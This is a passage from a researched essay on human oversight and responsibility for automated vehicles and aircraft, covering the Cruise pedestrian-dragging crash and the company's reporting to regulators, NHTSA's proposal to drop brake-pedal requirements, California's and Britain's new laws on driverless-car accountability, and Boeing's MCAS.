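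At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Less than 0.8 seconds after she landed, the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

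Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It calculated that the car could have missed her only if it had braked by the time she landed in its lane. Koopman is more critical, pointing out that the car accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, and that its software predicted conflicting paths for her and the Nissan but didn't account for a possible collision between the two.

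The second movement is much harder to excuse. After a collision, Cruise's software either made an emergency stop or pulled over, depending on how serious it estimated the impact to be. That estimate depended on where the object had been just before contact. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

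A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car stopped only because one wheel was spinning against her, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no broken part or software fault that contributed to the crash. The system had worked as designed, using an incorrect estimate of her position.

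### Why nobody stopped the car

Cruise had contractors who could intervene from a remote assistance centre in Arizona, perhaps 700 miles away, but none of them supervised the car continuously. They connected within five seconds of the impact, with slightly delayed audio and video. The car was already pulling over by then, and they had about four seconds before it stopped by itself.

Cruise gave differing accounts of whether its remote staff were connected when the car moved. Its chief operating officer wrote the next morning that the car had moved before they connected, according to a message quoted in the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report. Two weeks later, Cruise told California officials that the staff had been connected. Either way, their override was nominal for this manoeuvre, because the car didn't wait for them.

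Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have waited, because a car that has just hit something, possibly a person, should need a human's permission before it moves again. This would apply step approval to one rare and dangerous action. He suspects that the designers didn't require this because people kept criticising Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic. He also thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

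That seems right, and it makes the Cruise crash a better case for a human overseer than Tempe. Vasquez had to notice a pedestrian after many uneventful laps. Even a bored driver in the Cruise car would have been unlikely to miss that it had just run somebody over, and would then have had to keep it still. Exponent says that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Quinn Emanuel's report gives no figure for how often remote staff assisted Cruise's cars. Even a high rate would explain little about this crash, because a car that calls for help every few minutes at confusing roadworks may still not wait for help after a collision if its software has misjudged the type of collision.

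### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise answered to three agencies. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licensed its driverless cars, the California Public Utilities Commission let it charge for rides, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety for the federal government.

On the night of the crash, Cruise's managers were preoccupied with news reports that left out the Nissan and blamed the crash entirely on their car. At 3:45 am Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, looked at data from the remote centre and told colleagues that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where the dragging was discussed. Yet Cruise's press team kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

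Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second recording that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Cruise knew what they might ask, as notes from the preparation for the NHTSA briefing record the deputy general counsel's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". But Wood played the recording over a poor home internet connection, and the picture froze or went blank. Nobody from Cruise described to NHTSA or the DMV what they might have missed.

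NHTSA received the file a few hours later, but the DMV had to wait ten days. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the footage at its briefing ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present insisted they had played the full recording, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic search of Wood's computer couldn't resolve the disagreement. The city's transport, police and fire officials saw the recording that afternoon without interruption and immediately asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it.

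The written reports were worse, because internet problems can't explain what they left out. NHTSA requires these reports to describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise had a paralegal write the first one, and he said he hadn't known about the dragging. The deputy general counsel, who had known, approved a draft that didn't mention it. In a second report ten days after the crash, Cruise left out the dragging again and said it had nothing new to report.

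*Forbes* had already reported, on 6 October, that the car dragged the woman 20 feet, quoting Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. The DMV says it learned of the second movement from another government agency. When it asked for more footage, Cruise first showed it a different compilation, without the low front cameras that gave the clearest view of the impact and the pullover. Officials said this wasn't what they wanted, and Cruise uploaded the original recording the same day.

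Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. One of its stronger arguments was that Cruise was unlikely to hide from the DMV a recording it had sent to NHTSA on the first day. But the firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes make such admissions to avoid a trial, so this doesn't prove what any particular employee intended. Still, the admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's explanation that poor judgement and internet problems were to blame.

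### What happened to Cruise, and to the other driver

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| By 27 October 2023 | Cruise halts driverless operations in all its markets |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 automated driving systems |
| By mid-December 2023 | The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, has resigned; Cruise dismisses nine executives and lays off 24% of its staff |
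| January 2024 | Cruise offers California $75,000 to settle the utilities commission's case |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a civil penalty of $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The count of departures comes from Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The fine in the utilities commission's case could have reached $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA also had Cruise search its earlier crash reports, and the company found four more that needed extra detail. The deferred prosecution agreement lets prosecutors revive the criminal charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

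The two federal penalties total $2 million, and both were for what Cruise reported rather than how its car drove. The suspension did far more damage. It rested on two grounds, that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had been candid. Koopman still thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was arguably the main reason it had to shut down.

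Police cited the Nissan's driver for failing to yield and for leaving the scene, and judged that driver "most at fault". They also cited the pedestrian. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV was still referring to an "unknown third-party vehicle". Neither Quinn Emanuel's report nor the federal announcement of the criminal settlement names the driver or mentions an arrest. The driver who set off the crash seems to have escaped, while Cruise, which regulators could easily find and whose permits they controlled, paid heavily.

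This supports part of the argument for removal. In Arizona a criminal court sentenced the woman in the driver's seat, whereas in San Francisco the chief executive lost his job. But Cruise still looked for another human to blame. It spent the crucial first day blaming the Nissan's driver, much as the press had blamed the other drivers in the crashes of Google's test cars. The accusation was true, but it did not explain why the Cruise car moved again.

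The crash gives less support to the idea that exposure to blame makes a company careful. Cruise had run cars for two years without drivers who could take the blame, yet it still let the cars move off after a collision without asking a person first. It had also been warned in August 2023, when one of its cars collided with a fire truck, a passenger was hurt, and the DMV asked Cruise to scale back its operations. However, the company said the October crash was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. One crash can't show how careful Cruise would have been with drivers in its cars, but it does show that a company can make a basic safety mistake even when it has no driver to blame.

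### How the regulator stopped the fleet

Cruise could have grounded its fleet but chose not to. On 3 October its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the cars until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept operating with the same flaw for another three weeks.

The DMV then stopped them with a letter. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department can suspend a permit immediately and indefinitely when it sees an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies before it could resume. It could still test cars with a person behind the wheel, so the regulator in effect required a human driver again. By 2 November Cruise had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still in the October crash.

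To do this, the DMV's officials only needed to know what had happened. The morning after the crash, the department's director went to Cruise's offices for a scheduled meeting about expanding the fleet. He attended a briefing on the crash there but left without learning that the car had dragged anyone.

### The missing witness

A safety driver would have helped with this too, because the driver would have felt the car move off again and the police could have asked about it that night. An employee is not a fully independent witness, but has a memory and interests that the company doesn't control, as Vasquez's defence showed.

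Because the car had no driver, Cruise held nearly all the evidence. The police let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Some people outside Cruise's staff knew more, but they were its contractors. One, a remote operator, remembered seeing the woman on the hood and hearing the bumps. Another photographed a trail of blood at the scene. He was told to bring in his phone instead of posting the photos in the usual channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy.

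Cruise didn't interview the remote operators until more than a week after the crash. Quinn Emanuel didn't learn of the two who had described the car's second movement until after the layoffs in December, and then one declined to talk and the other didn't reply. Firefighters had found the woman under the car, but they couldn't tell from that alone that it had stopped and started again. City officials saw the second movement in a recording that Cruise chose to show them.

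Luu thinks the conduct that the law firm condemned was probably more open than that of most large technology companies. If so, another company in Cruise's position might have shown the DMV less, and the DMV might have found out later or not at all. Regulators could replace much of what a driver provides as a witness by requiring companies to send them every crash recording automatically. In Cruise's case, the full recording was ready at 2:14 am, more than nine hours before the DMV's briefing.

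## Rules for cars without steering wheels or brake pedals

Cruise's taxis had nobody in the driver's seat but still had a steering wheel and a brake pedal. Federal law required the pedal. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for cars that no human will ever drive, which would let manufacturers remove this override. If the argument for removal is right, it should then be clearer who is responsible when such a car fails. The proposal concerns brakes and doesn't address responsibility, but California and Britain have both passed laws that do. Britain passed its law before it had any driverless taxis.

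### The brake proposal

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 135 (FMVSS 135) has governed the brakes of cars and light trucks since 1995. It assumes a human driver, so it requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Under NHTSA's proposed amendment, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), only vehicles with manual driving controls would still need these, including robotaxis that kept a steering wheel. In a car without manual controls, equipment on board would have to apply both brakes, so a manufacturer couldn't rely solely on a signal from outside the car.

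Every car would still have to stop within the same distance. Testers measure that distance from the moment a foot applies force to the pedal, but in a car without one, they would measure from the moment the software sends the electronic command, as Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The parking brake would still have to hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes, and do so mechanically in case the power failed.

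These tests show that the brakes work when the software applies them, but not that the software will apply them at the right moment, as NHTSA acknowledges. The Uber car in Tempe had working brakes, but its software suppressed braking, so a car with the same fault could pass every test in FMVSS 135. NHTSA is developing separate standards for how automated cars behave in traffic. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to gather data for those standards, so they are probably some way from being finished. Until then, NHTSA will rely on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls, which it mostly uses after something has gone wrong.

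NHTSA extended the deadline for public comment on the proposal from 27 July to 26 August 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Until one takes effect, a manufacturer that wants to leave out the brake pedal needs an exemption. In July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told CNBC that the agency would "absolutely" consider ending any requirement for steering wheels in driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

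### What a passenger could do

NHTSA's safety reason for removing the brake pedal is that a passenger might press it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* quotes the concern that a manual control in a car with no driver "could pose as a safety risk through intentional or unintentional misuse". This is reasonable, since a child who stamped on the pedal on a motorway could cause a rear-end crash. A passenger who is reading or half asleep is also even worse placed than Vasquez was to judge when the car needs to brake, so the pedal would do almost nothing to prevent collisions.

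But passengers have other reasons to stop a car, many of which don't call for quick reactions. Someone may feel ill, see the car heading into floodwater, or realise a friend's coat is caught in the door. A button that told the software to pull over would work in most such cases, and would be safer than a pedal because the software could choose where to stop. NHTSA expects manufacturers to provide some means of this kind but doesn't propose to require one. In a footnote quoted by The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals*, the agency says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to direct the car to stop, or how the car should respond. Sidley reports that NHTSA will handle the matter through its defect powers for now and through performance standards later.

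Manufacturers could therefore make the stop control a red button or put it in a phone app, and the car might stop where it was or drive on to the next convenient kerb. A passenger who had learned to stop one robotaxi might not know how to stop another.

This seems at odds with NHTSA's plan for warning lights, which would require the brake fault light to be visible from every seat. Some companies had argued that only the software needs the information, but NHTSA tentatively disagreed, reasoning that passengers need it to decide whether and how to use the car. A passenger would therefore be warned of a brake fault but might have no way to stop the car. After a crash, a company could conceivably argue that the passenger saw the light and stayed in. That would make the passenger a new kind of nominal overseer, with less power than a safety driver and no training.

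### Zoox, and the end of AV STEP

Amazon's Zoox has obtained permission without waiting for the rule. Its robotaxi has four inward-facing seats and no brake pedal. In August 2025 the company asked for a temporary exemption from parts of eight federal standards, including FMVSS 135. It had to argue that complying would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. NHTSA agreed, and the exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028.

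Reports differ on how many cars this covers. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives 2,500 over the two years. NHTSA gives the limit as 2,500 a year for two years, or 5,000 in all. That matches Zoox's request for 2,500 in each 12-month period, described in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and can now charge for them if state and local authorities approve.

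NHTSA will attach conditions to the exemption through Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as the technology matures. The agency can therefore enforce these conditions while it monitors how the cars perform, without relying on anyone to react within seconds. For most dangers, this is a better safeguard than giving a passenger a brake pedal.

This arrangement may not last. The brake proposal is one of several amendments to standards that assume a driver, including those for gear selection and windscreen wipers. Once these amendments are complete, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. NHTSA counts this as progress because it spares manufacturers an application, but the application also lets the agency set conditions. At present, Zoox has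 to persuade NHTSA that its car is safe enough before selling it. A company whose car met the amended standards could sell any number, and NHTSA would have to find a defect before it could intervene. States could still impose their own limits, unless Congress overrode them.

On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA withdrew its January 2025 plan for a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies that joined would have reported on their operations and accepted some public disclosure in return for a possible route to exemptions. PRIA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* describes two levels, one for cars that relied on trained people to take over and one for cars that didn't. NHTSA would have published a list of participants with the scope and status of each operation, and independent assessors would have examined their safety.

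NHTSA dropped the programme mainly because it expected hardly anyone to join. Crowell quotes a carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which warned that for most applicants the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits. The National Safety Council instead wanted the programme to be compulsory. NHTSA pointed out that it still requires companies to report crashes, under an order it recently cut back to remove duplication.

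Withdrawing the programme probably lost little information, since a company with something to hide could have stayed out. Cruise left the dragging out of reports it was legally required to file, so it is unlikely to have volunteered more. The larger problem is that nothing compulsory replaced the programme. Regulators of driverless cars already depend heavily on the companies' data, and the industry has said it would rather not supply more.

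### How police and firefighters move a driverless car

Twelve days after proposing to remove the pedal, NHTSA (2026) wrote an open letter to developers, dated 8 July, describing "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. Morrison, who signed the letter, wrote that a human driver who impeded a rescue would face fines or even jail. He also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are "edge cases", the term Cruise's chief executive had used for the crash in San Francisco.

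Despite its tone, the letter is not binding. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, notes that it names no company and sets no performance standard. The letter summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month and reminded them of NHTSA's enforcement powers. It may still have had some effect. On 20 June an empty Zoox car had driven into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas, braked hard and stopped. A remote employee told it to reverse, and firefighters then put out cones. Zoox later recalled the software in 105 robotaxis, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*.

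A police officer's options for dealing with a car that is in the way depend on whether it has a steering wheel. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, uses ordinary cars with the controls left in, so an officer can drive one away, but only if Waymo agrees. The Culver City Police Department tells officers in a training bulletin (2024) to ring the company or press a button on the steering wheel, identify themselves and ask a representative to authorise manual mode. Waymo says in its protocol for emergency workers that its remote staff will confirm that the car will stay put and explain how to disengage the system, cut the power or take manual control. It can also send someone to the scene.

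Contacting the company works reasonably fast when somebody answers. In early 2026, a Waymo car got in the way after a shooting in Austin, and people pleaded with it to move. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a video of the standoff and scanned a code on the car to reach the company. About 30 seconds later he was in the front seat. He needed nearly another minute, with Waymo's help, to disengage the system and drive into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. That delay would be terrible for someone who is bleeding, but it is tolerable in many emergencies, and the officer did have a real override.

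Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* tells emergency workers to phone the company and ask it to immobilise the car, then to chock the wheels, because the car is quiet and they should never assume it won't move. To move it by hand, they have to push it in neutral or tow mode. Gizmodo quotes the instruction to steer by turning the front tyres by hand.

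The Zoox robotaxi weighs nearly 6,000 pounds. At a training session in Las Vegas, Zoox advised emergency workers to pull the car rather than push it if it blocked a road, according to Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*, a repost of a 2025 *Washington Post* report. When asked, Zoox said workers could not yet shut the car off manually, but that it was working on it. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) has a section on getting the robotaxi off the road.

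The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials who license drivers and enforce vehicle safety in the United States and Canada, opposes the brake proposal. Its comment (AAMVA, 2026) asks NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and emergency crews, and to settle how a passenger's stop control will work with the car's own braking before changing the standard. AAMVA agrees with NHTSA that remote braking should never be the only kind, and adds that anyone who drives a car remotely should hold a proper licence.

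The Transportation Trades Department (TTD) of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, goes further. It wants NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and set enforceable standards before it allows the cars on the road. TTD (2026) cites the agency's own July letter and notes that road crews, paramedics and bus drivers depend on cars behaving predictably around them. The unions also have jobs to protect, and they say that public transport will always need a human operator on board. Their argument for setting standards first still holds, because NHTSA has told the industry that its cars can't yet cope with fire engines, while proposing to remove the control that lets a firefighter move one of those cars.

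AAMVA's objection is really about manual controls as a set, since a brake pedal alone wouldn't move a stalled car, and a car designed without one is likely to have no steering wheel either. It is still the strongest objection to the proposal, because the emergency worker using the override is standing next to the car, can see what is wrong and has been trained to deal with it. The case for removing nominal overrides therefore doesn't apply to this one, and locking the controls until an emergency worker needs them could address NHTSA's worry about passengers.

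### The San Francisco power cut

All these procedures, whether or not the car has a steering wheel, assume that someone at the company is free to respond. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's cars began stopping at junctions with their hazard lights on, holding up traffic that was already disrupted. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

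Waymo explained a few days later what had gone wrong. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do, and its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But the cars sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

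The confirmation was a form of step approval, and it was usually sensible because a person looking at a camera feed can often tell what is happening at an odd junction. The problem was that many cars shared a small staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 500 minutes of work an hour, which nine people can just about handle. If a power cut makes each car send a request every five minutes, the work rises to 6,000 minutes an hour, enough to occupy 100 people. No company keeps 100 people on duty for a load that normally needs nine. These figures are hypothetical, but any shared override is most likely to fail when one event affects the whole fleet.

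Waymo could have dealt with this by hiring more staff, or by having waiting cars pull out of the way first. The main change it announced reduced its reliance on step approval by giving the software information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars. The change was probably right for this decision, since the cars had mostly handled dark junctions well and the waiting did harm of its own, but it doesn't show that cars should need less permission in general. After the Cruise crash, Koopman proposed that a robotaxi should need a person's approval to move after hitting something. That rule would produce few requests even in a power cut, and a wrong answer to one could kill someone.

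The power cut is more worrying for cars without steering wheels. A police officer who can't reach the company can't unlock a Waymo's manual controls, but Waymo could in principle give emergency crews a way to unlock them without a call. That wouldn't help with a Cybercab, which would have no steering wheel or pedals for them to use.

### Who gets the ticket in California

In September 2025, police checking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it but found nobody to ticket, and the department said its citation books had no box for "robot". The officers could only report the turn to the company.

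California's AB 1777, signed in 2024, took effect on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. "Manufacturer" here means the company that fitted the automated driving system, so Waymo receives the notice for a Jaguar it has converted.

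Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no automatic fine. A record of violations at the department that issues its permits could matter far more to Waymo than a fine of a few hundred dollars, given what the same department did to Cruise. Some people still think the notice lets companies off, because a human driver would have to pay for the same U-turn. Under the regulations that accompany the law, the department can also restrict a company in stages, for instance by limiting its fleet size or where its cars may go. That makes action more likely, because officials no longer have to choose between a warning and shutting down the business. Whether the system holds companies accountable depends on whether officials use the notices, and it is too new to judge.

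AB 1777 also requires companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency crews and fit cars with two-way voice communication. The regulations require staff to answer within 30 seconds. Officials can send an electronic message marking an area that cars must leave or avoid, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. This gives public authorities stop control within the marked area. It would have helped in the power cut, when the city had no quick way to keep more cars out of the affected streets.

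The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill in Congress from California congressman Kevin Mullin, would extend similar duties to the whole country. According to Fischer, it includes the same 30-second and two-minute limits, would allow authorities to close an area for up to 72 hours, and would enforce its requirements with civil penalties. NHTSA's July letter contains none of these duties.

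### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, sets a general rule for who is responsible. The Act defines a vehicle as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". If the system needs a person to watch the road, that person is the driver, with all a driver's duties. Vasquez and McGee would both have been drivers under this rule.

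If a car qualifies, the government can authorise it, and the authorisation must name a company that is responsible for how it drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. It will usually be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. It must still keep the car safe and legal after the sale, through software updates and changes in traffic rules. If the car breaks the rules, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

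The position of the people in the car depends on what the system can do.

| Situation | Who answers for how the car drives | What the person in the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs someone to watch the road | The driver | Everything a driver must do now |
| The car drives itself, and someone on board can take over | The authorised self-driving entity | Stay fit to drive and respond to a handover request |
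| The time allowed by a handover request has run out | The person who should have taken over | Drive |
| The car drives itself, and nobody on board has to take over | The authorised self-driving entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey | Nothing beyond a passenger's duties |

The person in the second row is the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, this person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, so if it runs a red light, the company is responsible. The immunity doesn't cover duties unconnected with driving, such as insuring the car or making sure children wear seat belts, and it doesn't protect someone who tampers with the system.

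Responsibility passes back to a person through a handover request, which the Act calls a transition demand. The car must give a clear signal and allow enough time for the person to prepare. It must keep driving safely in the meantime and, if nobody takes over, respond safely, for example by stopping. The last-moment alert in Uber's car could never have counted as a proper request. But the Act doesn't set how many seconds the person must get. The United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems let a car begin its own safe stop ten seconds after an unanswered request. Someone who has been watching a film for an hour may need longer than that to understand the road, and Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies to anyone who rarely drives. If regulators allow too short a period, the law will create a moral crumple zone by passing blame to people when they are least ready to take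 it.

When no user-in-charge is needed, as in a robotaxi, the passengers are not responsible for the driving. A licensed operator must oversee each journey and deal with breakdowns and obstructions. The authorised entity can also be the operator, but the separate licence should ensure that somebody is legally required to move a stranded car out of the road. American federal rules mostly leave this to the companies.

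The Act also makes it a crime for an authorised entity or licensed operator to give the government false or misleading information that bears on safety, or to withhold such information when it has a duty to provide it. The penalties are heavier when someone dies or suffers serious injury in a connected incident, and senior managers can be guilty as well as the company. American prosecutors had to use a general law on false records against Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its report, whereas in Britain the omission itself would be the offence. The Act also provides for inspectors, who will investigate incidents to find out what went wrong without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

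Compensation is a separate and simpler matter. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a car driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective before being paid.

Britain's approach to nominal overrides is quite different from NHTSA's. The user-in-charge may still have a working steering wheel and brake pedal, but the Act removes the duty to watch the road and the blame for failing to. This is close to what Grote and colleagues recommend, because accountability follows control. It also achieves the main aim of removing the controls while leaving them in the car.

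Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a special permit scheme, and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. Before then it has to write detailed regulations and a statement of safety principles. The Act requires those principles to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Nobody yet knows how readily the government will suspend an authorisation when a large company objects, or how courts will treat a user who was slow to take over.

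### Which should come first

There is a reasonable case for removing the controls before passing a statute. If a car has no brake pedal, its maker can't claim that someone inside should have braked. McGee's share of the fault reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed by about two-thirds, and a Cybercab passenger could hardly be at fault in that way. American courts already let victims sue manufacturers, and NHTSA can order recalls, so some rules would apply to these cars even without a new statute. If the cars turn out to crash less often than human drivers, a government that spends years drafting a statute first will have allowed preventable deaths.

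California's experience counts against relying on this, however. The state gave Cruise a permit to deploy cars without drivers in September 2021, but police could not issue even a formal notice for a driverless car's traffic offence until July 2026. For more than four years, removing the driver left a gap in responsibility for such offences instead of moving it to the company, and the legislature had to fill that gap. The missing driver made the gap obvious, which may have helped the law to pass, but anyone who asked in 2021 who would get the ticket could have pointed it out then.

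Assigning responsibility is also easier to undo than removing manual controls, because a government can amend a badly drafted rule but can't easily add steering wheels to several thousand cars whose passengers sit where the dashboard would be. If NHTSA finds in 2029 that emergency crews need manual controls, it will have to ground those cars or tolerate the problem. Assigning responsibility first therefore looks safer, and it doesn't have to wait for a statute as elaborate as Britain's. NHTSA already has an arrangement under which Zoox runs a limited fleet on conditions that the agency can tighten, and it could finish its rules on stopping, remote help and access for emergency crews while that arrangement continues. The danger is that the exemption will become unnecessary before those rules exist.

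## Pilots' authority in the Boeing 737 MAX and in Airbus aircraft

Airline pilots are far better placed to override a machine than a robotaxi passenger or a bored safety driver, because they train for years, work in pairs and will probably die if they get it wrong. Even so, Boeing and Airbus have disagreed for decades about how much authority pilots should have. A Boeing pilot who pulls hard enough can generally take the aircraft beyond its normal limits, while on a modern Airbus the computers block commands that would exceed them. In both makes, false sensor readings have led a computer to push the nose down while the pilots were trying to hold it up.

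### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose is high, the engine casings produce lift, which makes the nose rise more easily than certification rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and no longer holds the aircraft up. When the angle was high and a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Because MCAS relied on only one of the MAX's two sensors for this angle, according to the Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), a single faulty sensor could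 activate it.

Each MCAS activation lasted up to about nine seconds and could move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees. A pilot could interrupt it with a thumb switch that ran the stabiliser's electric motor, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. These details come from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. A pilot who reversed only part of each movement would find the nose heavier every time. Pulling the control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser, but they can't compensate once the stabiliser has tilted far enough.

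On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS, because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. That left pilots with the thumb switch and a pair of cutout switches. The cutout switches disconnected the electric motor, so pilots who used them had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel next to their seats.

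Boeing expected pilots to recognise a false activation of MCAS as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault for which they already had a checklist, and American guidance let it assume that they would respond within about four seconds. A congressional committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots were likely to be slower, since neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

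### Three crews with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees wrong, and their installation test didn't reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped it with the cutout switches and continued to Jakarta. After landing, they reported some of the faults but left out the cutout switches and the stick shaker, a stall warning that had vibrated the captain's column throughout the flight. This account comes from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

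The same aircraft took off the following morning as Lion Air Flight 610, with a different crew. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and heights. Once the flaps were fully retracted, MCAS ran for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which disables MCAS, and trimmed the nose up. But the crew had no way of knowing why extending the flaps helped, and they later retracted them again.

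Over the next few minutes the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with his thumb switch. The crew had begun the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds and never identified the stabiliser as the problem. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT blames the crew's difficulties on many alerts, repeated MCAS activations and frequent radio calls. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, which would have pointed to the real fault.

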